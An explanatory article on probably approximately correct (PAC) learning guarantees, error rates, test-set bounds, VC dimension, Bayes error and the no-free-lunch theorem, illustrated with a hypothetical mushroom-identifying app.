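# Probably correct for most cases: what a learned rule guarantees, and why it misclassifies some inputs

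## What a learned rule promises

Machine learning is a way to create a computer program without writing out its steps by hand. Developers collect example inputs with their correct answers, and an algorithm searches for a function that fits the examples. The developers then apply this function, called a *learned rule*, to inputs for which nobody has supplied an answer. Spam filters work this way, as do programs that transcribe speech or name the object in a photograph. A learned rule comes with a weaker guarantee than a rule that a programmer has proved correct, because its developers can claim, at best, that it is probably right about most of the inputs it will meet. "Probably" and "most" qualify that claim in different ways.

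### From a written rule to a learned one

A programmer writing a routine to identify leap years starts from the definition that a leap year is divisible by 4, unless it is a century year not divisible by 400. She turns this definition into a few lines of code and can argue from the code that the routine is correct for every year, including years she never tested.

A programmer has no such definition to start from when the inputs are photographs. Many people can recognise a chanterelle, but none of them can define a picture of one in terms of pixel brightness. The theory textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) groups image understanding with driving and speech recognition, as tasks that people do routinely but cannot explain well enough to turn into a program. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) makes the same distinction, and counts a program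 as learned if someone acquired it by any means other than explicit programming.

Suppose a phone app labels photographs of mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Its developers gather photographs and ask experts to judge which of the two each mushroom is. The collection is the *training sample*, and the expert's verdict on a photograph is its *label*. A learning algorithm then picks one rule out of a *hypothesis class*, the set of rules it can return. If the app uses a neural network, the class contains one rule for each possible setting of the network's numerical weights. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a smaller example, in which somebody new to an island wants to predict from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good. The hypothesis class might consist of all rectangles, each of which counts a papaya as tasty if its colour lies between two limits and its softness between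 two others, so the algorithm has to choose only four numbers.

The class needs some restriction because an algorithm that can return any function may return one that fits the training examples but does badly on new inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a rule that stores every training example with its label and gives all other inputs one fixed label. It makes no mistakes on the training sample, but in their illustration half of all inputs have the other label, so the rule is wrong half the time on new ones.

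### The population and the error rate

The app's users therefore care about how well the rule classifies the photographs they will take, not how well it did on the training sample. To cover those photographs, the theory assumes a *population*, a probability distribution from which the inputs come. For the app, this can be thought of as all the photographs that users take, with each kind weighted by how often it turns up. One in 1,000 of these photographs shows a death cap, a mushroom that can kill the person who eats it.

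The *error rate* of a rule is the probability that it misclassifies a photograph drawn at random from the population. If *h* is the rule, *x* a photograph and *y* its correct label,

error rate of *h* = P[ *h*(*x*) ≠ *y* ].

Nobody can observe this number directly, since nobody has the whole population to hand. The developers can estimate it. They draw 10,000 fresh photographs at random, have experts label them, run the finished app on them and count 50 errors. The observed rate is 50/10,000, or 0.5%, which is one photograph in 200. That figure is a fact about 10,000 photographs. The error rate over the population is a different quantity, probably close to 0.5% but not necessarily equal to it. (About ten of the test photographs should show death caps, if the draw was typical, and the figure of 0.5% does not reveal how the app did on those ten.)

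Estimating a rule's accuracy on the population from its test score requires conditions that are fairly easy to break. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on what test scores can support, lists three: the rule must be independent of the test data, the test examples must be drawn independently from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. Developers break the first condition if they look at the 50 errors, adjust the app until it gets them right, and then report the improved score on the same 10,000 photographs.

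Statisticians abbreviate the condition on the draws as "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. Independence fails if one hiker uploads thirty shots of the same clump, because the developers learn little more from thirty near-copies than from one photograph. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes how violating each part of the condition affects the error estimate. With dependent data, the observed error rate may approach the true one more slowly than the theorems imply, or never approach it. If the new inputs come from a different distribution, the estimate may accurately measure the wrong quantity.

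Researchers disagree about how often the assumption holds in practice. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) cites the statistician Peter Grünwald, who thinks it may be quite realistic in some situations, and Glenn Shafer, who is more sceptical. Making the assumption true for a mushroom app would take real work. If developers buy their sample from a field guide, the photographs will be better than the ones users take.

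### Why the promise has hedges at all

In the chapter *Machine Learning Basics* of their textbook *Deep Learning*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) write that machine learning promises rules that are "probably correct about most members of the set they concern".

Inferring a general rule from a limited set of examples is not a valid deduction, because the examples can all be true and the rule false. To deduce a rule about every member of a set, you need information about every member. The developers of an app that classifies pictures don't have that. Even a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, can take about 10^24,082 different forms, and any training sample will cover only a negligible fraction of them. The developers can therefore claim only that the learned rule is probably correct for most cases, which a finite sample can support.

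The argument does not apply to the leap-year routine, although its programmer has not tried every year either. The definition of a leap year and the code both cover every year, so she can check one against the other. The developers of the mushroom app can read all the weights of their rule, but they have no exact statement of which pictures show poisonous mushrooms, so they have nothing to check the weights against.

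David Hume set out this difficulty in 1739, in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, and again more briefly in 1748. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument around the example of bread. All the bread of a certain appearance that we have eaten has nourished us, and we expect the next loaf to do the same. This inference seems to need a principle that cases we have not observed resemble those we have. Pure reasoning cannot support the principle, since "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change". Experience cannot either, because an argument from experience (the principle has held so far, so it will go on holding) already assumes the principle. Hume concluded that no argument of either kind supports such inferences, though he did not deny that people make them or that they mostly serve people well. Philosophers still disagree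 about whether he was right and how much follows if he was.

Statistical learning theory assumes what Hume wanted an argument for. Sterkenburg observes that the i.i.d. condition already acts as a kind of "uniformity of nature" principle, so the problem of induction remains. Goodfellow and colleagues also concede that their hedges do not remove the whole difficulty, since by the "no free lunch" theorem no learning algorithm beats any other on average over all possible populations.

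*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) offers a more hopeful reply, taken from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accuses Hume of a logical error. Every induction needs some assumption, but it does not follow that every induction needs the same one. On this view, the app's developers need to defend only a local assumption, rather than the uniformity of nature. They could argue, for instance, that next autumn's users will photograph the same sorts of mushrooms, in the same sorts of light, as the people who supplied the sample.

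Sober grants that a local assumption needs support from another induction, which has its own assumption, so a regress replaces the circle. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds the regress less troubling, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that he has settled the matter. The change still helps someone who has to judge an app, because they can ask where the photographs came from and sometimes get an answer.

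### What "probably" attaches to

The word "probably" is needed because the sample may be unrepresentative. Suppose, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David do, that 70% of the papayas on an island are tasty. A newcomer who tastes five at random has a chance of 0.3^5, about 1 in 400, of getting only bad ones. The algorithm may well then return the rule "no papaya is tasty", which is wrong about 70% of the island's papayas. The algorithm worked as it should, but the sample was misleading. With ten papayas, the chance of getting only bad ones falls to about 1 in 170,000. More examples reduce it further but never to zero, so the guarantee has to allow for it. The probability of drawing an unrepresentative sample is usually written δ (delta).

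"Most" refers to the share of the population on which the rule is right. Even a good sample leaves some details open, so the learned rule will be slightly inaccurate. ε (epsilon) is the largest error rate the developers will accept. Each picture counts toward the error rate according to how often it occurs in the population, so a rule can be wrong about a huge number of possible pictures without raising its error rate if no user will ever take them.

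Suppose 1,000 teams each build a mushroom app, using their own random training sample from the same population, under a guarantee with δ = 5% and ε = 1%. On average, at least 950 of the teams will get a rule that is wrong on at most 1% of photographs. The 5% limits the share of unlucky teams, whose rules are wrong more often than that, and the 1% limits the share of photographs that each lucky team's app misclassifies. The guarantee doesn't limit how often the unlucky teams' apps are wrong, so one might misclassify 2% of photographs and another 40%.

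A team has one rule, and its error rate is either above 1% or not. Sterkenburg cautions that the 95% describes the procedure before anyone draws a sample, so it does not directly follow that this particular rule has a 95% chance of being good. That would be a statement about how confident to be in the rule, and reaching it takes a further step. He mentions two traditional ways to take that step, from the statisticians Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman. In Fisher's, one reasons that either the rule is good or something improbable happened in the draw. In Neyman's, one adopts a policy of acting on such guarantees because the policy will seldom lead to error in the long run. Sterkenburg accepts that guarantees of this kind justify a method, and most practitioners take the further step without noticing it.

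Any conclusion from the test on 10,000 photographs is also only probably correct, but here the uncertainty comes from the choice of test photographs. The app is already finished, so the effect of its training sample is fixed. The test sample may still mislead the developers if it happens to contain unusually easy photographs, which would make the app seem more accurate than it is.

### A fixed rule with fixed mistakes

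After training, the app's rule is a fixed function, so the same photograph gets the same label every time. Neither "probably" nor "most" describes how the app behaves when somebody uses it. Goodfellow and colleagues write that machine learning offers "only probabilistic rules", which can be misread to mean that the app labels each photograph at random. The rule is uncertain only before training, because it depends on a random sample. The photographs that the trained rule gets wrong form a definite set, even though nobody has a list of them, and the error rate is the probability that a random photograph falls into that set.

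Suppose a second app computes the correct label for every photograph but then flips it at random one time in 200. If the first app's error rate really is the 0.5% measured in the test, the two apps are wrong equally often. A user of the second app can submit each photograph three times and take the majority answer, which is wrong only if at least two of the three labels flip. That happens for about one photograph in 13,000. Resubmitting doesn't help a user of the first app, because any photograph it mislabels once it will mislabel every time, so the error rate stays at one in 200.

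Some rules answer at random by design. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the framework of David Wolpert, who proved early versions of the no-free-lunch theorem, allows a classifier to assign each input a probability distribution over labels instead of a single label. That design choice is unrelated to the hedges in the guarantee, which apply in full to rules with no randomness.

A second photograph of the same mushroom is a new input, and the app may label it differently, because a change of angle or light can move a picture into or out of the set that the rule misclassifies. The two labels are not independent evidence, though. Both pictures show the same cap and stem, so whatever caused an error on the first is likely to be present in the second.

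## Stating the guarantee and computing it

The number of examples needed to guarantee a learned rule depends on how small developers want ε and δ to be, and on how many rules their algorithm can choose from. For large neural networks, the resulting guarantees are still weak, and developers usually get a stronger guarantee by testing the finished rule on fresh examples.

### Valiant's definition

The guarantee goes back to Valiant, who wanted to know what a machine could learn in a feasible number of steps. In his set-up, the learner receives random examples of a concept and can ask an "oracle", perhaps a human expert, whether any given case falls under it.

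Valiant called a class of rules learnable if a single algorithm works for every rule in the class and every probability distribution over the examples. With probability at least 1 − 1/*h*, the algorithm must find a rule that misses at most a fraction 1/*h* of the examples. The learned rule may miss genuine cases but never accepts a wrong one. The algorithm's running time may grow only as a polynomial in *h*, the number of variables and the size of the rule. The user chooses *h*, and setting it to 100 gives at least a 99% chance of a rule that misses at most 1% of examples.

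To see why Valiant allowed any error at all, suppose the developers describe each mushroom by 20 yes-or-no features, such as a yellow cap or ridges that run down the stem. A mushroom is a chanterelle exactly when it has every feature on a checklist the developers don't know. A simple case of Valiant's algorithm starts with all 20 features on its own list. Whenever it receives a chanterelle, it removes every feature that mushroom lacks. It never removes a feature that is on the checklist, because every chanterelle has all of those.

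If one chanterelle in ten million is white, a yellow cap does not belong on the checklist, but the algorithm will almost certainly never receive the white specimen that would remove it. The algorithm therefore can't be relied on to find exactly the right checklist, even for a rule this simple. Valiant says the same of his own examples, a feasible number of which cannot reliably determine even a single list of this kind. If a small error is acceptable, the wrong checklist is good enough, because it misses only one chanterelle in ten million. By his formula, about 4,900 chanterelles are enough for *h* = 100. He thought that perhaps the paper's main technical discovery was that whole classes of rules become learnable in feasible time once the learner may be slightly wrong.

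Valiant used *h* for both the chance of failure and the size of the error, but noted that two separate parameters would be more precise. Later authors adopted two. In the version that Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues (2021), in *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps*, use, a hypothesis class is PAC learnable if there is an algorithm and a sample size *m*(ε, δ) such that

P[ error rate of the learned rule ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

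whenever the algorithm receives at least that many independent examples. The same sample size has to work for every population, and for every correct labelling that some rule in the class matches perfectly. Developers can therefore compute it without knowing what their users photograph. Some authors also require a polynomial running time, as Valiant did, but Tassarotti and colleagues do not.

### How many examples are enough

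If a hypothesis class contains a finite number of rules, |*H*|, a short counting argument gives the sample size. The argument assumes that one of the rules is perfect. The algorithm returns any rule that fits all *m* training examples, and there is always at least one because the perfect rule fits them. But a bad rule, meaning one with an error rate above ε, could also fit them all by luck.

A given bad rule labels a random example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε. Since the examples are independent, the probability that it labels all *m* correctly is less than (1 − ε)^*m*.

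There may be many bad rules, though never more than |*H*|. The chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so

P[ some bad rule fits all *m* examples ] ≤ |*H*| (1 − ε)^*m* ≤ |*H*| e^(−ε*m*).

The second inequality holds because 1 − ε is never larger than e^(−ε). The developers want this probability to be at most δ. Setting |*H*| e^(−ε*m*) ≤ δ and taking logarithms gives

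*m* ≥ ( ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ) ) / ε.

With 20 features there are 2^20 possible checklists, or about a million, since each feature is either on the list or off it. The natural logarithm of that number is only 13.9.

| Largest acceptable error rate (ε) | Chance of a misleading sample (δ) | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1,847 |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 2,768 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 184,700 |

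Increasing confidence takes far fewer extra examples than increasing accuracy. The developers can make a misleading sample 10,000 times less likely by collecting 50% more examples, but an error rate 100 times smaller takes 100 times as many examples.

No finite sample brings ε to zero, since the formula divides by it. The checklist has only 2^20 possible inputs, so if all of them are equally common, a rule with an error rate below 1 in 2^20 makes no errors. But the formula gives about 19 million examples for that error rate, and it would be less work to have an expert label each of the million or so possible descriptions once. There are far too many possible photographs to label them all.

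The guarantee also assumes that the class contains a perfect rule. Without that assumption, a similar argument limits the gap between a rule's error rate on the sample and its error rate on the population, but the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the allowed gap. Keeping the gap below one percentage point for all 2^20 checklists, with δ = 1%, takes about 92,300 examples instead of 1,847.

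A large enough sample helps only if an algorithm can find a rule that fits it. Valiant illustrated this with ciphers. If a cipher has 128-bit keys, and each key defines a rule that turns a message into one bit of its encrypted form, there are 2^128 such rules. With ε = δ = 1%, the formula gives a sample size of only 9,333. Any key that fits all these examples is probably good enough to predict the cipher's output. But finding such a key amounts to breaking the cipher, which no feasible algorithm can do if the cipher is secure. Valiant concluded that some functions are easy to compute but not learnable in his sense.

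### Thresholds and the VC dimension

The counting argument fails for a class with infinitely many rules, even a very simple one. Tassarotti and colleagues consider a scientist who diagnoses a disease from the level of a protein in the blood. Patients have the disease if their level is at or below some threshold *t*, which she doesn't know. Any number could be the threshold, so |*H*| is infinite.

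Her algorithm uses the highest level she has seen in a patient with the disease as its threshold. This estimate is never above *t*, so the rule misclassifies only patients whose levels fall between the estimate and *t*. If at least one training example falls in the range just below *t* that contains 1% of the population, the estimate does too, and the error rate is at most 1%. A single example misses this range with probability 0.99, so 100 independent examples all miss it, leaving the error rate above 1%, with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The scientist needs 459 examples to bring that probability below 1%.

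Tassarotti and colleagues found a small gap in textbook versions of this proof. The proof assumes that some range contains exactly 1% of the population, but such a range may not exist. For instance, if the instrument rounds its readings, a quarter of all patients might share a single value, and widening the range to include that value would raise the share of patients it contains from zero to 25% in one step. The theorem is still true, and choosing the range more carefully repairs the proof. Tassarotti's team checked the repaired version with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof.

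The threshold class is learnable despite its size because its rules can label a set of inputs in relatively few ways. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures this variety. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. A threshold can give a single blood reading either label, but no threshold can label the lower of two different readings healthy and the higher one diseased, so the VC dimension is 1. For the rectangles that sort papayas by colour and softness, it is 4. It is no higher because, given any five papayas, a rectangle that contains the ones with the most extreme colour and softness also contains the rest.

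A class is PAC learnable from a finite sample, for every ε and δ, if and only if its VC dimension is finite, a result that *The Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) traces to work of the 1980s. If *d* is the VC dimension, any algorithm that fits its training sample succeeds with a number of examples proportional to

( *d* ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ) ) / ε.

The dimension *d* thus replaces the ln |*H*| of the finite case. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that no algorithm can do much better on every population. For some populations, the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to (*d* + ln(1/δ))/ε. High accuracy therefore requires many examples because some populations are hard to learn, not because the counting argument is weak.

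### What the bounds amount to for large networks

A neural network stored on a computer belongs to a finite class, so the counting formula applies to it. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, has 25.6 million weights. If each weight takes up 32 bits, there are 2^819,200,000 possible rules, and by the formula about 57 billion examples would be enough for ε = δ = 1%. ResNet50 was trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs. With that many examples, the formula gives an upper bound of about 44,000% on the error rate, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The formula also assumes that the network fits every training image.

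Researchers call a bound *vacuous* if it guarantees no more than we would know without it. Bounds based on the VC dimension have this problem, and *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) notes that the standard ones often exceed 100%. Yet large networks do classify new inputs well. The bounds are loose because they cover every rule available to the algorithm, including a vast number it would never return.

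One way to improve on these error bounds is to compress the network. A rule that fits in 300 bits is one of at most 2^300, however many weights the network had before compression. A related approach, *PAC-Bayes*, has the developers assign probabilities to the possible rules before they see the data, and penalises a learned rule according to how far it departs from those probabilities. Both approaches now give bounds below 100% for real networks, although the bounds usually apply to an altered version of the network instead of the one in use.

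*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) bounds the original network's error rate using a simpler stand-in that has its own guarantee. Whenever the original is wrong, either the stand-in is also wrong or the two disagree, so the original's error rate is at most the stand-in's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. Developers can measure disagreement on unlabelled photographs. For a network that misread 0.50% of handwritten digits in testing, a compressed stand-in gave an upper limit of 3.45%, with 99% confidence. An older type of bound, based on the size of the weights, gave about 300 million per cent for the digits. On small colour photographs, the network's test error was 5.84% and the stand-in method gave a limit of 35%.

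Their tightest limits, 1.79% for the digits and 17.4% for the photographs, came from stand-ins trained on a random part of the data and checked on the rest, which is already a form of testing.

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, divided the space of images into 200 regions and used the spread of the training images across them to derive upper limits on the test errors of 30 unmodified ImageNet classifiers. For one network with 645 million weights and a test error of 11.8%, their best limit was 30.3%, with 95% confidence. This is a real guarantee for an unaltered network of that size, but it contains little information about the network itself. When they chose the regions at random, each network's limit was its training error plus the same 36.65 percentage points. A network with a test error of 20.3% got a lower limit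 than the one with 11.8% because it had fitted its training images more closely. The method also needs a lot of data. When Bazinet and colleagues tried it on the handwritten digits, they got a limit of 87%.

Progress on language models has been similar. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied models with billions of weights given extra training on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Only the extra training depended on the new examples, so they had to compress only the changes it made. Their guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of what the models scored. To achieve this, they made the changes nearly 15,000 times more compressible, and the compressed models kept 84–97% of the accuracy of the models they were trained to imitate.

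Guarantees about the original training are looser. For GPT-2 Small, an early language model, *Sparse Semantic Dimension* guarantees a loss of at most 14.84 bits in predicting the next piece of text. Random guessing gives 15.62 bits, and the model's measured loss was 7.37. Such guarantees may improve, since *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds that tighten as models and their training data grow together.

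Even a tight bound may not explain why a network does well on new inputs. *Position* (2025), a critique of such measures, examined one family of compression bounds and found that most of each bound's value came from errors that the compression introduced. This matters more to theorists than to someone judging an app, who only needs the bound to be true and low. But the bounds aren't low enough yet. According to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026), the best of them are still significantly weaker than the estimates developers get by testing on data they have set aside.

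### The test-set bound

The mushroom app's developers can use the 50 errors they counted in 10,000 fresh photographs to put an upper limit on the app's error rate over the whole population.

If the true error rate is *p*, the number of errors in the test follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 10,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. The developers can try out different values of *p*. If it were 0.6%, a test would show 50 errors or fewer about 11% of the time, so the result would not be very surprising. At about 0.63% the probability falls to 5%, and at any higher rate it is lower still. The one-sided 95% limit is therefore about 0.63%. In general, for *k* errors in *n* photographs, the limit is the largest *p* for which

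P[ at most *k* errors in *n* photographs, if the error rate is *p* ] ≥ δ.

If the true error rate is above the limit, the test result had a probability of less than δ. Bazinet and colleagues point out that no tighter limit is possible from the error count, because the calculation uses exact binomial probabilities. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, argued that researchers should switch to reporting their results with this bound. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) also recommends the exact binomial calculation whenever each answer is either right or wrong.

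This calculation does not use the number of weights. The counting argument needed |*H*| because the training examples had influenced which rule the algorithm returned, so it had to account for every bad rule in the class. The test photographs had no influence on the app, so here we only have to account for one rule. Zhu and colleagues likewise find that, in their setting, the penalty for complexity drops out once the model is independent of the data used to assess it.

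An error rate of 0.50% on 10,000 fresh images gives a 99% limit of about 0.69%, far below the 1.79% to 21.5% that the methods of Bazinet and colleagues gave for a digit classifier with the same test error. Increasing the confidence by reducing δ from 5% to one in a million raises the app's limit only from 0.63% to about 0.92%.

The developers do have to pay for labels on 10,000 photographs that they can't use for training. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) notes that a test bound can be used to evaluate a classifier but not to learn one, so the bound doesn't help them build the app.

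### How the test-set bound goes wrong

The most common mistake is to use the same test set repeatedly. Suppose the developers build 1,000 versions of the app, all with a true error rate of 0.5%, and run every version on the same 10,000 photographs. If the versions make their errors independently, the one with the fewest errors will make only about 29. The developers pick that version and compute an upper limit of about 0.4% on its error rate, which is below the true 0.5%. Bazinet and colleagues note that the error rate on a dataset becomes a biased estimate once the choice of rule depends on that dataset.

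If the developers fixed the list of 1,000 versions in advance, they can correct for this by dividing δ by 1,000 before doing the calculation, for the same reason that |*H*| appears in the counting formula. The limit for a version with 50 errors then rises only from 0.63% to a little over 0.8%. The correction is harder if they look at the results before deciding what to build next, because they would have to count every version they might have built.

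If they adjust the app until it makes no errors on the test set, the formula gives a limit of 0.03%, even if the true error rate has hardly changed. They need new photographs to test the new version.

Repeated shots of the same mushrooms also make the limit too low. Suppose the 10,000 test photographs show only 400 clumps, with 25 near-identical shots of each, and the app gets either all or none of a clump's shots right. The 50 errors then come from two clumps out of 400, and the correct 95% limit is about 1.6%, not 0.63%. This kind of adjustment doesn't help if the test photographs come from a field guide.

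δ is the chance of drawing a test sample with so few mistakes that the limit on the error rate comes out too low. For a 95% limit, δ is 5%. People misread it as the chance that a given answer is wrong. Choosing a smaller δ raises the limit but doesn't change which mistakes the app makes.

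## Finding out which errors can be removed

The mushroom app's 50 test errors may have different causes. Better training might remove some of them, and more examples or more careful experts might remove others. A few might be unavoidable for any app that sees only the photograph. Whether a learned rule must misclassify something depends on where its errors come from. The hedges in the PAC guarantee don't mean that every learned rule must, though people sometimes read them that way.

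### When the photograph does not settle the answer

Suppose 2% of photographs show one of two mushroom species that look identical from above. In 70% of these pictures the mushroom is edible, and in the other 30% it is poisonous. A fixed rule has to give identical pictures the same label, so it makes the fewest errors by calling them all edible. It then mislabels 30% of that 2%, or 0.6% of all photographs, and no amount of data or computing power will lower that figure.

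This remainder is the *Bayes error*, the error rate of the best possible rule. If η(*x*) is the probability that a mushroom which looks like photograph *x* is poisonous, the best rule picks the likelier label for each photograph, and

Bayes error = average over the population of min( η(*x*), 1 − η(*x*) ).

Guessing at random doesn't help. An app that called a random 70% of these pictures edible would be wrong about 42% of them, which is 0.84% of all photographs. (The rule with the fewest errors is a terrible one to eat by, since the error rate counts a poisoned user the same as a wasted chanterelle.)

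The app's test error of 0.5% is compatible with a true error rate of 0.6%. If the app's users photograph this pair of species, the app is already about as good as any app could be, and collecting more photographs of the same kind would waste money.

A different kind of input might still reduce the Bayes error, which depends on what the rule receives as well as on the population. If the two species have spores of different colours, an app that also asks for a spore print can tell them apart, and the 0.6% disappears. Developers will rarely know how close the app is to the limit, because they would need η(*x*), which they can't estimate by counting when almost every photograph in the sample is unique.

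### When the algorithm does not return the right rule

Some errors occur because the hypothesis class doesn't contain the right rule. Suppose the developers return to checklists of 20 yes-or-no features and want one for edible mushrooms in an area where only two species are edible. Chanterelles have yellow caps and ridges, and ceps have brown caps and pores. A checklist that accepts both species can't include any of these four features, so it also accepts any poisonous mushroom that has the remaining features. More examples won't remove this error. *Understanding Machine Learning* distinguishes this *approximation error*, which even the best rule in the class makes, from the *estimation error* that comes from picking a worse rule.

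The developers can fix the problem with a richer class, in which each line of the checklist can accept either of two features. Four lines are enough to separate the two species from the rest: "yellow cap or brown cap", "yellow cap or pores", "ridges or brown cap" and "ridges or pores". A mushroom passes all four only if it has a yellow cap and ridges, or a brown cap and pores.

Valiant proved that lists like these are learnable too. The algorithm starts with all 210 possible lines (20 single features and 190 pairs) and deletes every line that some edible specimen fails. But by his formula, the developers need about 42,900 examples for a 99% chance of missing at most 1% of edible mushrooms, compared with about 4,900 for the simple checklist. Without the extra examples, they only replace one kind of error with another.

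Large neural networks rarely have this problem, because their classes are so rich that they usually contain a good rule. Training may still fail to find it. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments by Zhang and colleagues on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The networks were large enough to represent a correct method for solving simple logic puzzles. After training, they could solve new puzzles from the same source perfectly and yet do no better than chance on puzzles generated in another way.

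Training can make a perfect rule worse. György and colleagues cite a demonstration by Van den Broeck, who started with a transformer whose weights solved a logic problem exactly and showed that further training on instances of the same problem could destroy the solution. Because the number of errors is very hard to minimise directly, training usually minimises a smoother quantity that also depends on how much probability the network gives to each correct answer. The weights that minimise this quantity may get some inputs wrong.

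### Wrong labels and vague ones

Suppose the experts mislabelled 20 of the 10,000 test photographs. A perfect app would disagree with them on all 20 and appear to have an error rate of 0.2%. Some of the 50 errors in the test may therefore be the experts' own. Rechecking those 50 photographs would take little work, but the corrected error rate would be too low, because any photographs that the app and the experts both got wrong are among the 9,950 that nobody rechecked.

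Scattered mistakes in the training labels often have a limited effect, because correct labels on similar photographs outnumber them. Consistent mistakes are worse. If the experts always mistake one poisonous species for an edible one, the app learns to do the same. If the same experts also label the test photographs, the app's wrong answers match their labels and are counted as correct.

Perfect labels would not remove every error either. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses learning theory to analyse the confident falsehoods language models produce, and concludes that their training objectives would lead to errors even if the training data contained none.

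Sometimes there is no correct label. A chanterelle becomes unfit to eat as it rots, but not at any particular hour, and two experts who know everything about a specimen may still disagree about it. Whether the app's answer counts as a misclassification then depends on which expert supplied the label. The developers can settle this with a definition, for instance by calling a chanterelle edible if it was picked within the last three days. Each chanterelle then has a definite label, but if a photograph doesn't show when it was picked, the definition has replaced the vagueness with Bayes error.

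### What a sample leaves out

Even with perfect labels and a perfect training procedure, the sample will be missing some inputs. If an input has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance that it is absent from 10,000 independent examples is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 0.37. The learned rule will still label that input, but the label has to rest on an assumption, such as that mushrooms which look alike are equally safe to eat. The assumption may well be a good one, but the developers have to base it on something other than the missing example.

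György and colleagues use this to derive a lower limit on the number of examples needed. Suppose two rules in the class disagree only on inputs with total probability *p*. A sample of fewer than 1/(2*p*) examples has a better than even chance of containing none of those inputs, in which case its labels are consistent with both rules. So for at least one of the two rules, the algorithm has a probability of at least 1/4 of failing to identify it when it produced the labels.

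They illustrate this with two rules for comparing whole numbers. One tests whether the left number is at least as large as the right, and the other tests whether it is strictly larger. The rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens about once in 4.3 billion pairs of random 32-bit numbers. Any algorithm therefore needs at least about 2.1 billion random examples to tell the rules apart reliably. If it returns the wrong one, the error rate is 1 in 4.3 billion, which is very low by the standards of the PAC guarantee, but a programmer would still call the error a bug.

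An algorithm could still succeed with less data if it happened to favour the right one of the two rules. Many common algorithms can't, because they favour neither. Swapping the two numbers and also swapping the labels turns "at least as large" into "strictly larger". Training a simple neural network in the usual way treats the two labels alike and the two inputs alike, so it doesn't favour either rule. By György and colleagues' argument, such an algorithm needs the billions of examples even if this is the only rule it has to learn. More flexible algorithms generally need more data, because they have fewer built-in preferences and so more alternatives to rule out.

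### The no-free-lunch theorem

The developers can guarantee much less if they assume nothing about the correct labelling. The *no-free-lunch theorem* in *Understanding Machine Learning* covers any algorithm that learns to assign one of two labels from a sample of at most half the possible inputs. For every such algorithm, there is a population, and a labelling that some rule matches perfectly, for which the algorithm has at least a 1/7 probability of returning a rule with an error rate of at least 1/8. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) formalises the result so that a computer can check the proof.

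The proof takes 2*m* equally common inputs and considers every possible way to label them. A sample of *m* examples covers at most half of these inputs. On each of the others, the algorithm's answer is wrong under half of the labellings. Averaged over all labellings, its expected error rate is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so at least one labelling gives an expected error rate of 1/4 or more. For that labelling, the error rate must reach 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. If the probability were lower, the expected error rate would be below 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4, even if the error rate were 100% whenever it reached 1/8.

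With 20 features there are about a million possible descriptions of a mushroom, so the theorem applies to samples of up to 524,288 examples. 1,847 examples are enough for an error rate of 1%, with 99% confidence, but only because we assume that one of the checklists is correct.

David Wolpert concluded from his original theorems that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain his reasoning with bowls of oats that can be hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose we have tasted six of them. That leaves four possibilities for which of the other two are tasty. Any prediction about those two is entirely right in one case, entirely wrong in another and half right in the remaining two, so no way of learning from the first six does better on average than any other.

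Critics objected that this average gives every labelling equal weight, which amounts to assuming a world where what we have tasted tells us nothing about what we haven't. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, denies that he assumes this, and points out that one can also average over all the possible ways of weighting the labellings and still find that no algorithm does better than another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald had already responded to this argument in his earlier work, saying that it only raises the same question again, since he now gives equal weight to every weighting. That seems right, but it doesn't undermine Wolpert's practical point that somebody who says only that the world is regular, without saying how, has given no reason to choose one algorithm over another.

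Sterkenburg and Grünwald's own answer is that many standard algorithms were never supposed to work from data alone. They take two inputs, the data and a *model*, which in our case is the hypothesis class, and the user has to supply both. We can then ask how well the algorithm does relative to that class. If it returns the rule with the fewest errors on *m* examples, its expected error rate exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most

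√( ln |*H*| / (2*m*) ).

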